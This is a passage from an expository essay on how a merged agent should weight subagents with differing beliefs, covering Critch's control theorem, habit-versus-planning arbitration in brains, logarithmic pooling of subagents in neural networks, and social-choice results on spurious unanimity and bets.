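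The last step of the proof fails if the priors differ, because the same set of states then has two probabilities of rain. Alice and Bob have different priors, so their open disagreement about the cake doesn't violate the theorem. Cowen and Hanson explain that people with common priors would believe the same thing given the same information. That is a lot to assume about strangers, but it is more plausible for two drives that share an evolutionary history and a lifetime of experience. If the drives do have common priors and can learn each other's forecasts, nothing the walker sees will move the weights.

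### Same evidence, different forecasts

Aumann's theorem is about reasoners who draw every conclusion their evidence supports. Brains have limited time and memory, so two subagents can process the same evidence differently and make different forecasts.

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) models two systems that choose actions in the same brain. The planning system learns which action leads where and calculates an action's value by searching through its consequences. The habit system stores only an expected reward for each action and adjusts it with experience. In the simulations, the two systems started out equally uncertain and learned from the same trials, but their estimates differed. Each new experience immediately affected all of the planning system's estimates, while its effect on the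 habit system's estimates spread more slowly, from each situation back to the one before it.

This kind of disagreement doesn't quite meet the control theorem's condition, since the two systems haven't finished learning from each other. If the planning system could pass on its results without using any computation, sharing them would be better than betting on the difference. Limited computation therefore justifies a weight shift only where communicating enough to remove the disagreement would take too much computation.

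Ngo gives a reason to expect deeper disagreement. He points out that expected utility theory treats beliefs and goals as separate, while real agents represent both with the same concepts, so a change of concepts changes both. A climbing subagent might sort days into climbable and unclimbable, and a comfort subagent into dry and wet. A drizzly day with firm rock could be both climbable and wet, so the two would be forecasting different things. The control theorem requires both to forecast the same observations, so the agent would have to translate their forecasts before it could compute a likelihood ratio.

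Ngo also draws on active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats a goal as a prediction held so rigidly that the agent acts to make it come true instead of revising it to fit the evidence. One reader objected that this definition would also count many biases and addictions as goals.

The theory also makes it hard to shift weights according to forecast accuracy, because an unmet need would look like a bad forecast. Suppose a hunger subagent "predicts" food in the next hour with 90% probability because it wants food, and a rival subagent predicts it with 30%. Each hour without food multiplies hunger's odds relative to the rival by 0.1/0.7, or 1/7. After three such hours, its odds have fallen by a factor of 343, just when the body needs it to have more influence. A brain that gave influence to accurate subagents would therefore have to judge them on forecasts kept separate from their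 wants.

### Habit and planning

Neuroscientists have good evidence that control of behaviour moves between systems in one brain. Much of it comes from experiments in which hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food magazine for a pellet. The experimenters then make the pellets less attractive, by feeding the rats before the test or pairing the pellets with illness, and test whether the rats still press the lever when no pellets arrive.

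After moderate training, rats press a lever less for food they no longer want, but after long training on a single lever and reward, they keep pressing. Rats with damage to the dopamine supply of the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, don't develop this habit even after long training. Rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex develop it after only moderate training. The system that produces habits and the system that responds to whether the food is wanted can apparently each run behaviour without the other.

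Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain uses whichever system has the less uncertain estimate. In their model, each system has a probability distribution over the value of each action, and the brain uses the system whose distribution has the smaller variance. Both systems gradually discount old experience because the world may change, so their uncertainty never falls to zero. The planning system also loses some accuracy with each step it searches.

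Daw and colleagues simulated the lever task and averaged the results over 250 runs. The planning system was more certain early in training. The habit system later became the more certain of the two about pressing the lever, two steps from the food, but not about entering the magazine, one step away. In a version with two actions and two rewards, averaged over 1,000 runs, the planning system kept its advantage even for the lever, because there was less experience with each action. The rats showed the same pattern, although the evidence about entering the magazine is thinner. The model accounts for the direction of each effect, but Daw and colleagues weren't trying to fit the exact rates at which rats press levers.

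The resemblance to the control theorem is limited. The brain in this model compares how sure each system is now, whereas the theorem multiplies the probabilities that each subagent gave to past observations. More importantly, Daw and colleagues describe both systems as pursuing "identical rational ends". Both estimate the chance of the same reward, so the shift changes which system is in control but not the animal's goals.

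This is consistent with a rat pressing a lever for food it doesn't want. In the model, the rat's habit system is only out of date, and no subagent with an old goal has taken over. The habit system's stored number doesn't include which food the lever produces, so it doesn't fall as soon as the food loses its appeal. It would fall if the rat pressed the lever and ate the pellets again.

Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural Computations Underlying Arbitration between Model-Based and Model-free Learning*, looked for such a process in people. They scanned volunteers' brains and estimated the reliability of the habit and planning systems from each one's recent errors. The habit system's errors were in predicting reward, and the planning system's were in predicting which situation would come next. Activity in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, on both sides of the brain, tracked the two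 reliabilities. According to Caltech's *Pinpointing the Brain's Arbitrator*, a university account of the study, the arbitrator gives control to planning by inhibiting habit, much like braking a car that is in drive.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, repeated the approach with 24 adults, 22 of them in a scanner. On each trial, participants made two choices in a row to win a silver, red or blue token. At the start of the trial, they saw how many cents each colour was worth, and these values changed from trial to trial. In some blocks, a choice led to its usual result 90% of the time, and in others 50%. The final choice offered two options in some blocks and four in others.

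Kim and colleagues expected people to rely more on habit when the choice was harder. Instead, people planned more when there were more options, and fell back on habit only when the task was both complex and unpredictable. The habit and planning systems still shared the goal of earning the most money, and could differ only on how to do it.

Effort may also affect control. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* reports that monkeys with damage to the ventral striatum leaned towards choosing by action instead of by stimulus, and responded faster. It suggests that they may have defaulted to the less demanding strategy. The control theorem has no term for effort, so this kind of shift would not be a weight shift in the theorem's sense.

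Brain scans show only that activity correlates with reliability, but *Neurostimulation Reveals Context-Dependent Arbitration Between Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports causal evidence. When experimenters passed weak currents through the scalp over the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, excitatory and inhibitory currents shifted control between planning and habit in opposite directions.

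It is less certain that the two systems are separate. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) found that a signal in the ventral striatum carried both systems' predictions, in the proportions that best explained people's choices. They had expected it to carry only the habit system's predictions. If the systems mix their predictions this early, it is harder to treat them as subagents with beliefs of their own.

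In a later review, *Why and how the brain weights contributions from a mixture of experts*, O'Doherty, Lee and colleagues (2021) extend the idea to any number of systems. They argue that each system, or "expert", proposes a strategy for action, and that the brain tracks how reliable each system's predictions are and gives more control to the more reliable ones.

### Weights from recent errors

One model of this kind gives a formula that we can compare with the control theorem. In *Value signals guide abstraction during learning*, an agent consists of several learning modules, each of which represents the task differently. The agent's action is a weighted sum of the actions the modules choose. Module j's weight is proportional to exp(−v × Eⱼ), where v is a scaling factor and Eⱼ is a running average of the module's squared prediction errors. After each trial,

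new Eⱼ = γ × old Eⱼ + (1 − γ) × (latest error)²,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the module's past fades.

If Eⱼ were the sum of all past squared errors instead of a running average, this would be the control theorem's rule for subagents whose forecasts are bell curves of equal width. The running average changes the long-run weights. Suppose an action is rewarded on 70% of trials, and one module always predicts a 70% chance of reward while another always predicts 50%. Their squared errors average 0.21 and 0.25. With v = 10, the better module's weight fluctuates around 0.60 however long the experiment lasts, whereas under the control theorem it would approach 1.

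The running average also adapts faster. If the payoff rate drops to 50% and γ is 0.9, the other module catches up after about seven trials, however long the earlier phase lasted. The control theorem's weights would take nearly as long to recover as that phase lasted. A brain that expects the world to change has good reason to forget, but if it does, it isn't carrying out the kind of agreement Alice and Bob made.

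All the modules in this model learn from the same reward. If each module instead looked after a different need, such as hunger or thirst, and the formula scored it on forecasts of its own need, a thirst module in a desert would gain influence by correctly predicting that it would find no water, even though searching there is hopeless. The control theorem avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities that different subagents gave to the same observation. An experiment on whether a mind follows the theorem would need two subagents with different needs, a forecast of the same event from each, and a measure of whether the better forecast changed how much that subagent's need counted afterwards. The experiments on habit and planning don't test this, because they give both systems the same reward.

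Some forum writers discuss hypotheses about minds that no experiment described here has tested. One commenter mentions theories in which the brain runs something like a bidding process, and the subagents that have predicted best gain more influence. Another supposes that subagents that perform poorly lose bargaining resources and then count for less in later decisions. Ngo suggests that subagents could bid for the right to carry out their plans, because simply picking the plan with the highest claimed value would reward them for exaggerating. He offers this as a design for a theory of agents, not a finding about brains.

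### Subagents in a neural network

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) go further than Ngo's earlier argument and derive a subagent's goals from its beliefs. They model each subagent as a probability distribution over a finite list of outcomes. Its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives it. They choose this utility because training rewards language models for giving high probability to the text they see.

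The network combines its subagents by logarithmic pooling. To find the pooled probability of an outcome, we raise each subagent's probability to the power of its weight, multiply the results and rescale them so that all outcomes sum to 1:

P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ.

The weights β sum to 1. Taking logarithms shows that the pool adds up the subagents' weighted utilities, as Harsanyi's formula does, and then converts the total back into probabilities. Many neural networks also compute their output by adding up scores and converting the total into probabilities, so any division of those scores into parts amounts to a logarithmic pool.

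A subagent gains by joining if its expected utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own. Suppose the climbing subagent gives the forest path 80%, the summit 19% and the hut 1%, while the comfort subagent gives the forest path 80%, the summit 1% and the hut 19%. With equal weights, the climbing subagent's results are as follows.

| Distribution of outcomes | Forest path | Summit | Hut | Climbing subagent's expected utility |
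|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 80% | 19% | 1% | −0.54 |
| Plain average of the two | 80% | 10% | 10% | −0.81 |
| Logarithmic pool | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.51 |

Both subagents gain from the logarithmic pool because it moves probability towards the forest path, which both favour. The plain average makes each one's least likely outcome ten times as likely as before, so both lose from it.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that plain averaging always fails in this sense, since no member can gain without another losing. They compare it to drawing a dictator at random. The weighted sum of the members' gains is zero or less because a mixture is at least as uncertain as its members are on average, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms.

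Logarithmic pooling also fails when there are only two outcomes. Suppose two subagents give the summit different probabilities. The pooled probability lies between them, so pooling makes the summit more likely than the first subagent's probability and less likely than the second's. The first subagent gains only if its own probability is above one half, and the second only if its own is below one half. Since the first subagent's probability is the lower one, they can't both gain.

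The paper proves that, with three or more outcomes, there are groups of any size in which everyone gains. It also proves that some groups are incompatible, meaning that at least one member loses under any positive weights. Even when every member gains, a member's own subagents may not gain. For example, a walker might gain by joining a climbing club while the walker's comfort subagent loses.

A subagent's gain from merging is measured against an unusual baseline, in which the subagent on its own draws outcomes at random from its distribution. If the climbing subagent instead maximised its expected utility, it would take the forest path every day and get −0.22, which is better than the pool's −0.51. Compared with what it would get by maximising on its own, a subagent never gains from a merger, and the subagents Harsanyi and Critch write about do maximise.

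The members are also hard to identify. Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that any distribution can be split into any number of different subagents, with almost any weights. A network's outputs therefore can't show which subagents it contains or how much weight each one has. They acknowledge that their subagents need not correspond to any circuit or persona inside a trained model.

### Letting those weights move

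The pool's weights stay fixed unless something outside the pool, such as a prompt or further training, changes them. The paper works out how a small change in the weights alters the network's behaviour. For example, it proves that if someone strengthens a benevolent persona while keeping overall behaviour close to what it was, and no like-minded persona loses weight, an opposed persona must gain weight. But it gives no rule for changing a subagent's weight based on the accuracy of its forecasts.

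Logarithmic pooling doesn't need such a rule to stay consistent over time. Pooling distributions over whole courses of events and then conditioning on what has happened gives the same result as conditioning each subagent's distribution first and then pooling with the same weights. This is because each subagent's probability for the past is a constant factor, which disappears when we rescale. With equal weights, a pool of the two rain forecasters who always say 70% and 50% therefore starts at about 60% and stays there after a thousand days of evidence for 70%, while the mixture in the control theorem moves towards 70%.

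For the weights to track accuracy, each subagent would need a forecast separate from its goal. Otherwise subagents would gain weight for predicting outcomes that the pool itself had caused. Suppose the climbing subagent gives the summit 80% each day, the comfort subagent gives it 20%, and the walker's behaviour is a random draw from their pool. With equal weights, the walker has a 50% chance of going up on the first day. If the walker does, updating on the likelihood ratio raises the climbing subagent's weight to 0.8, which makes a second ascent 68% likely. A second ascent raises the weight to 0.94 and makes a third 76% likely. After the first day, there is only a 40% chance that the weights will ever be equal again, and in the long run one subagent ends up with nearly all the weight by luck. The control theorem avoids this by conditioning the probability of each observation on the agent's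 own actions.

The test for joining would also have to change. In the example with three outcomes, the comfort subagent stops gaining once the climbing subagent's weight passes about 0.56. One observation would push the weight that far if the climbing subagent had given it 1.3 times the probability that the comfort subagent had. A merger with moving weights could therefore fail the paper's test after one observation, even if both subagents had good reason to join. The test would have to compare whole policies at the start, using each subagent's own beliefs, as Critch and Russell do.

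## Should better forecasts earn more say over goals?

Suppose the subagents do hold separate beliefs and the merged agent can score their forecasts fairly. Most people would give the more accurate subagent more influence over what the agent expects. The control theorem also gives that subagent more influence over what the agent pursues, a result Critch calls a little counterintuitive.

### The case for paying out

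In Critch's account, weight shifts because each subagent accepted the terms on the basis of its own beliefs, not because accuracy is assumed to deserve a reward. In one of his examples, Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. Alice asks the machine to favour her values if the Horsemen come and Bob's if they don't. From equal weights, their arrival would raise her weight to 0.82 and their absence would lower it to 0.11. Both are happy with this in advance. If they refused on principle, they would give up an improvement that both wanted, just as they would by splitting the cake evenly and getting 20 each when they could each expect 27.

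The unused gain can determine whether a merger happens. If Alice and Bob each had another offer worth 22, neither would join a robot that always split the cake, but both would join one that followed the colour policy. Critch had such choices in mind, including two nations deciding whether to build a powerful AI system together or race each other. If a principle against bets led the nations to build rival systems, both might be worse off.

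The gain depends on beliefs that can't both be right. Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the colour policy, or 54 between them, but it delivers 30 in total whether the cake is red or green, compared with 40 from an even split.

### From "is" to "ought"

The colour of a cake is not evidence of who ought to eat it. But the hidden variable B in the proof of the control theorem makes it evidence by linking the facts to whose utility should be pursued. Critch notes that people often regard this mixing of "is" and "ought" as a type error, which means treating one kind of thing as another. The mixture contains the error even if Alice and Bob each keep their beliefs separate from their goals.

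He suggests that a change of weights might feel like "finding an answer" to a moral question. This draws on the common intuition that moral questions have objective answers, which people can discover by observing the world. He offers the suggestion as an interpretation of the mathematics and does not propose a way to test it.

Even if he is right about the feeling, that wouldn't show the answer was correct. Two walkers could live through the same run of fine summers. In the first, the climbing subagent had expected fine summers and the comfort subagent wet ones, while in the second these expectations were swapped. The first walker comes to feel that achievement matters more than ease, and the second comes to feel the reverse. They draw opposite moral conclusions from the same weather because their goals happened to start out paired with different beliefs.

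Forecasts matter for a goal that is only a means to something else. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, remark that everyone wants peace and prosperity but people disagree widely about how to achieve them. Suppose the comfort subagent wants to stay in the hut only because it expects a storm to injure the walker, and the climbing subagent also wants to avoid injury. The better forecaster of storms should then prevail, but the merged agent can do this by changing its beliefs about storms, without changing the weights. Accuracy alone therefore justifies more say over facts but not over final goals. The only justification the control theorem supplies for more say over final goals is that the subagents made a bet.

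### A duel that both men want

The strength of that justification depends on whether an agreement still counts when it rests on conflicting beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn, although either can back down. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. A man who thinks he will win with probability p expects p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5 from the duel, so he wants to fight if p is above 5/6. Each is at least 85% sure he will win, so both want to fight.

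Exactly one of the two men will win the duel, so if one man's chance is q, the other's is 1 − q. Their expectations are then 6q − 5 and 1 − 6q, which add up to −4 whatever q is, so no single belief could make both of them want the duel. Yet the ordinary Pareto condition would require society to rank the duel above no duel, because both men want it. This is another case of what Mongin calls spurious unanimity. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society shouldn't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place.

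Mongin's own example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, fast-changing neighbour. Some of the poor country's people want the bridge because they expect it to sweep away their old way of life. The rest expect it to bring only a little convenience, which is all they want. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if the people agree, and they all do. Mongin thinks that their agreement counts neither for nor against the bridge. A preference alone gives an outside observer no reason to rank one option above another, so the reasons have to come from the people who hold it. Here their reasons conflict, and the observer has no way to choose between them.

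People can also reach this kind of agreement about a decision procedure, which brings the problem closer to a merger. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment each believe that more than two-thirds of the voters are on their side, so they all vote for a rule that requires a two-thirds majority.

Mongin's argument concerns someone who judges on other people's behalf. He separates it from democratic sovereignty, the principle that a people's decisions are legitimate because the people made them. He thinks spurious unanimity probably creates a difficulty for that principle, but not one serious enough to call it into question. If we treat a merged agent as a contract between Alice and Bob, their informed consent authorises the colour policy, even though one of them has misjudged the odds. If the agent's task is to work out what is good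 for them, their consent is poor evidence that the policy is good for them, because it depends on at least one mistake. The contract reading suits companies and nations better than it suits the drives in one head, because those drives never negotiated an agreement.

### Pooled beliefs and fixed weights

People who reject the bet need another rule for the merged agent. Gilboa and colleagues keep the Pareto condition only where beliefs don't conflict. They call an option a lottery if all individuals agree on the probabilities of its outcomes, and they require society to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. They prove that this condition holds exactly when society's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs.

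The result about beliefs is surprising, because the condition covers only events whose probabilities everyone agrees on. The proof begins with an event that every individual thinks is 50% likely. Suppose society gave it 60%. Take two outcomes, x and y, where society prefers x. One option gives x if the event happens and y otherwise, and a second option does the reverse. Every individual is indifferent between the two options, whatever they think of x and y, but society prefers the first. This violates the condition, so society must also give the event 50%. Gilboa and colleagues extend this to all events, using the assumption that events can always be divided more finely.

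The weights on beliefs sum to 1, but without further conditions some can be negative, so a merged agent could be surer of red than Alice is. The theorem also allows a dictator. Conditions that make every weight positive rule out both. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Mori, 2026) reaches a similar form without the Pareto condition, by requiring society to defer to a person whenever only that person's outcome is at stake. Society's utility is then a weighted sum of what each person wants for themselves, and its beliefs again combine the individuals' beliefs.

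With equal weights throughout, the 2004 rule produces a robot that thinks the cake is equally likely to be red or green and always splits it. The robot would give up nothing to see the colour, and Alice has no reason to misreport her belief about it, because her report can't change her share.

Under the rule, the merged agent has one set of probabilities and one utility function, and both subagents keep their say over goals however badly they forecast. In return, Alice and Bob each give up the 7 points they expected to gain from the bet.

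Averaging beliefs has its own flaw, which Mongin demonstrates with an urn in which 10% of the balls are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. They then estimate the chance that the total number of white balls drawn is even, meaning zero or two. Someone who drew a white ball puts this at 10%, because that requires the other person to have drawn white too. If both say 10%, any weighted average of their estimates is also 10%. But an observer who knows the set-up can infer that both drew white, so the total is certainly even.

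Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, object to the 2004 rule on the grounds that people may agree on a probability only because each lacks what the other knows. They add that anyone who knew people's beliefs well enough to apply the rule could have pooled those people's information instead. In the urn example, the problem disappears if the two people hear each other's answers, since each can then work out what the other drew. Subagents that have finished learning from each other, as the control theorem assumes, would not make this mistake.

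### What happens to the weights inside the pool

The 2004 rule uses separate weights for goals and beliefs. The goal weights stay fixed, but if the merged agent updates its pooled belief by Bayes' rule, the belief weights change by the same formula that the control theorem gives for influence over goals.

In the example with two cakes, Alice gives each a 90% chance of being red and Bob gives each 10%, independently. With equal weights on their beliefs, the pool gives the first cake a 50% chance of being red. If it is red, the weight on Alice's beliefs rises to 0.9, and the pool gives the second cake a 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% chance of being red. The robot still splits the second cake, because the goal weights are still equal.

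Someone could keep the belief weights fixed too, by averaging the subagents' beliefs again after each observation. Pivato and Tchouante point out that this generally gives a different answer from updating the average. After a red cake, Alice still gives a 90% chance that the next one is red and Bob still gives 10%, so the new average is 50%.

The difference can make the robot abandon its plans. Suppose it may guess the second cake's colour after seeing the first. A correct guess is worth 10 to both Alice and Bob, a wrong one 0, and declining to guess 6. At the start, the best plan after a red first cake is to guess red, which is worth 8.2 under the pooled prior. A robot that averages their beliefs afresh values any guess at 5 and declines. To stay time consistent, the pooled agent has to let its belief weights change, just as the agent in the control theorem does with its goal weights.

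Belief weights can stay fixed if the robot combines beliefs with a weighted geometric average instead. Pivato and Tchouante report that Franz Dietrich used this average in 2021 to obtain a result like the 2004 one. Lee, Kondor and Ngo use the same method, called logarithmic pooling, for neural networks. With fixed weights, the robot would never abandon a plan, but it would also never learn that Alice was the better forecaster.

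### Excluding bets

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a second rule, which accepts deals between people who disagree as long as the disagreement isn't what makes the deal attractive. The paper compares two mathematically identical trades. In one, two people each have an apple and a banana, and they swap so that the one who prefers apples gets both apples and the one who prefers bananas gets both bananas. In the other, Ann and Bill each have a dollar. Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks there is a 1/3 chance. They agree that Ann will get both dollars if it does and Bill will get both if it doesn't, so each expects $1.33.

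An outsider has no reason to argue with someone's taste in fruit. But Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil, and no shared belief would let both of them gain. Gilboa and colleagues therefore define a narrower kind of improvement. One option no-betting-Pareto dominates another if

- everyone prefers it by their own beliefs, apart from people who are indifferent between the two in every state of the world;
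- there is some single belief under which they would all still prefer it.

A start-up passes this test even though its founder and her backer disagree. Agnes thinks her company has a 90% chance of earning $10 million, but she won't risk her own $1 million on it. Barry thinks the chance is only 30%, but he doesn't mind risk, so he puts up the money in return for half the profit. He expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. If they agreed on the probability, both would still want the deal as long as it was above 1/6, because the deal moves the risk to the person who minds it less.

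The colour policy fails the test because no shared probability p of red makes both people prefer it to an even split. Alice prefers it only if 30p is above 20, so p must be above 2/3, and Bob only if 30(1 − p) is above 20, so p must be below 1/3. The even split doesn't dominate the colour policy either, because both people prefer the colour policy by their own beliefs. The criterion secures agreements like the one between Agnes and Barry, but it leaves some pairs of policies unranked, including this one, so a robot that followed it would need a default or another rule to choose between them.

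The criterion also assumes that beliefs can be right or wrong in a way that tastes can't. Some decision theorists regard probabilities only as part of a formula that describes a person's choices, so they see the oil bet as no more suspect than the trade in fruit. Gilboa and colleagues accept that this view is coherent, but reply that people ask experts for probabilities, criticise each other's odds, and change their minds when they learn more. That reply is weaker for a subagent whose beliefs and goals share the same concepts, because an observer may be unable to tell its mistakes from its tastes. Gilboa and Samuelson also reconsider the definition in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, arguing that it may be too narrow for people who aren't Bayesian.

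In 2014, the economists Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong proposed a belief-neutral criterion that lets an observer reject a bet without knowing whose belief is correct. The observer considers every reasonable shared belief, which means each party's own belief and every weighted average of them. A plan is inefficient if, under each of these beliefs, some other plan is better for someone and worse for no one. The table applies this criterion to the cake, with Alice's expectation listed before Bob's.

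| Shared probability of red | Colour policy | A plan that ignores the colour | Its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27, 3 | Whole cake to Alice with a 75% chance, otherwise split | 27.5, 5 |
| 70% | 21, 9 | Whole cake to Alice with a 20% chance, otherwise split | 22, 16 |
| 50% | 15, 15 | Always split | 20, 20 |

Below 50%, the same plans work with Alice and Bob swapped. The colour policy is therefore inefficient whichever belief is correct, while always splitting is efficient under every belief. The observer can conclude this without deciding who is right about the colour or comparing Alice's utility with Bob's.

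The criterion doesn't determine which plan is best when that depends on the disputed fact. Suppose the robot has to guess the colour of a single cake before seeing it, with the same prizes as before. If the probability of red is 90%, guessing red is better for both Alice and Bob than declining, but if it is 50%, declining is better for both. The belief-neutral observer can't rank these plans, although Alice and Bob want the same thing. A robot with a pooled belief of 50% would decline.

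### Agreeing on the odds

Pivato and Tchouante object to using one theorem to settle both collective beliefs and the weights on people's welfare. They see the choice of beliefs as a question about evidence and the choice of weights as a question of ethics, so they give each its own condition.

For welfare, they rely on events whose odds people nearly agree on, however much they disagree about other things. Suppose Alice expects a cake to weigh about 900 grams and Bob expects about 1,100, and each spreads probability smoothly around that figure. They disagree about the first digit of the weight. But both think the sixth decimal place is almost equally likely to be odd or even, and their odds get closer with each further decimal place. Henri Poincaré used the same idea in 1912 to explain why people agree about the odds of a roulette wheel without knowing exactly how it spins.

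The Pareto condition in this theory applies only to people's preferences in the limit, as their probabilities for such events converge. It holds if and only if the merged agent's utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities. It doesn't restrict the merged agent's beliefs, which could come from pooled evidence, the best forecaster or somebody else. A separate condition covers choices between two outcomes that everyone ranks the same way. If each person has a single set of probabilities, this condition makes the merged agent's beliefs a weighted average of theirs.

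This avoids the problems in the duel and urn examples, and it works even for people who can't settle on exact probabilities. But it ignores shared preferences that depend on other kinds of event, so Alice and Bob's wish to bet on the colour has no effect on the robot. They could still bet on the sixth decimal place, but that is only a coin toss, worth 15 to each of them, and both prefer to split the cake.

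### When subagents reserve judgement

The duellists were each sure of their chances. A fixed weighted sum might work for less certain subagents, since they could agree more easily. In one standard model, due to Truman Bewley, a person has a set of probabilities. The person judges one option at least as good as another only if it does at least as well under every probability in the set, and otherwise reserves judgement.

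Eric Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that, for such people, the ordinary Pareto condition makes the merged agent's utility a weighted sum of theirs. It also means that the merged agent can consider a probability plausible only if everyone with positive weight does. If Alice thinks the chance of a red cake is between 40% and 90%, and Bob thinks it is between 10% and 60%, the merged agent can give both of them weight by keeping its own beliefs between 40% and 60%. If their ranges don't overlap, one of them gets no weight.

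Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that overlapping ranges aren't enough if people find some probabilities more plausible than others. When only Alice cares which of two options is chosen, the merged agent has to accept her preference. If she has positive weight, it can do this only if the probabilities it finds most plausible are all among those she finds most plausible. The same is true of Bob. If Alice's most plausible value is 52% and Bob's is 50%, no probability meets both requirements, so one of them must have a weight of zero, even if each regards the other's figure as almost as good.

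Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, study a merged agent that must also respect people's doubts. Their condition, Pareto*, is that if nobody judges X to be at least as good as Y, the merged agent doesn't either. This leads to a dictator over goals in almost every case, even when everyone has the same set of probabilities. The exception is when everyone with positive weight holds the same single, exact probability.

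In their example, two politicians both put the chance of state A between 20% and 80%. A reform gives Ann 30 in state A and −70 in state B, and gives Bob the reverse, while the status quo gives both of them 0. Ann expects 10 from the reform if the chance of A is 80%, and Bob expects 10 if it is 20%, so neither can judge the status quo to be at least as good as the reform. Under Pareto*, the merged agent therefore can't either. But with equal weights, the reform scores −20 in both states, so the merged agent must prefer the status quo whatever it believes. Ann and Bob share a set of beliefs, but each doubts the status quo because of a different part of that set, so their agreement is spurious too.

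The trouble here comes from uncertainty about facts, not from doubt in general. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) apply the same condition to people who agree on the probabilities but are unsure of their own tastes, so that each has a set of utility functions. In this case the condition doesn't produce a dictator. For every way of picking one utility function from each person, the merged agent must have a utility function that is a weighted sum of those picked.

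The 2025 paper also has a version that avoids dictatorship when people disagree about facts. It applies the condition only where everyone ranks the relevant outcomes the same way. For every combination of the individuals' probabilities, the merged agent's set must then include a weighted average. If Ann says 60% to 80% and Bob says 20% to 30%, the merged agent can't adopt only 80%, because the pair 60% and 30% requires a probability between those two. Respecting people's doubts in this way may leave the merged agent unable to rank some of its options.

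These theorems don't refute the control theorem, for the same reason that the older impossibility theorems don't. But moving weights don't work well with vague beliefs either. If Alice's probability for red lies anywhere from 60% to 90% and Bob's anywhere from 10% to 40%, the likelihood ratio for a red cake lies anywhere from 1.5 to 9. If they start with equal weights, Alice's new weight could be anything from 0.6 to 0.9. She gets the whole cake if her weight is above 2/3 and half if it is below, so the rule doesn't determine how much she gets.
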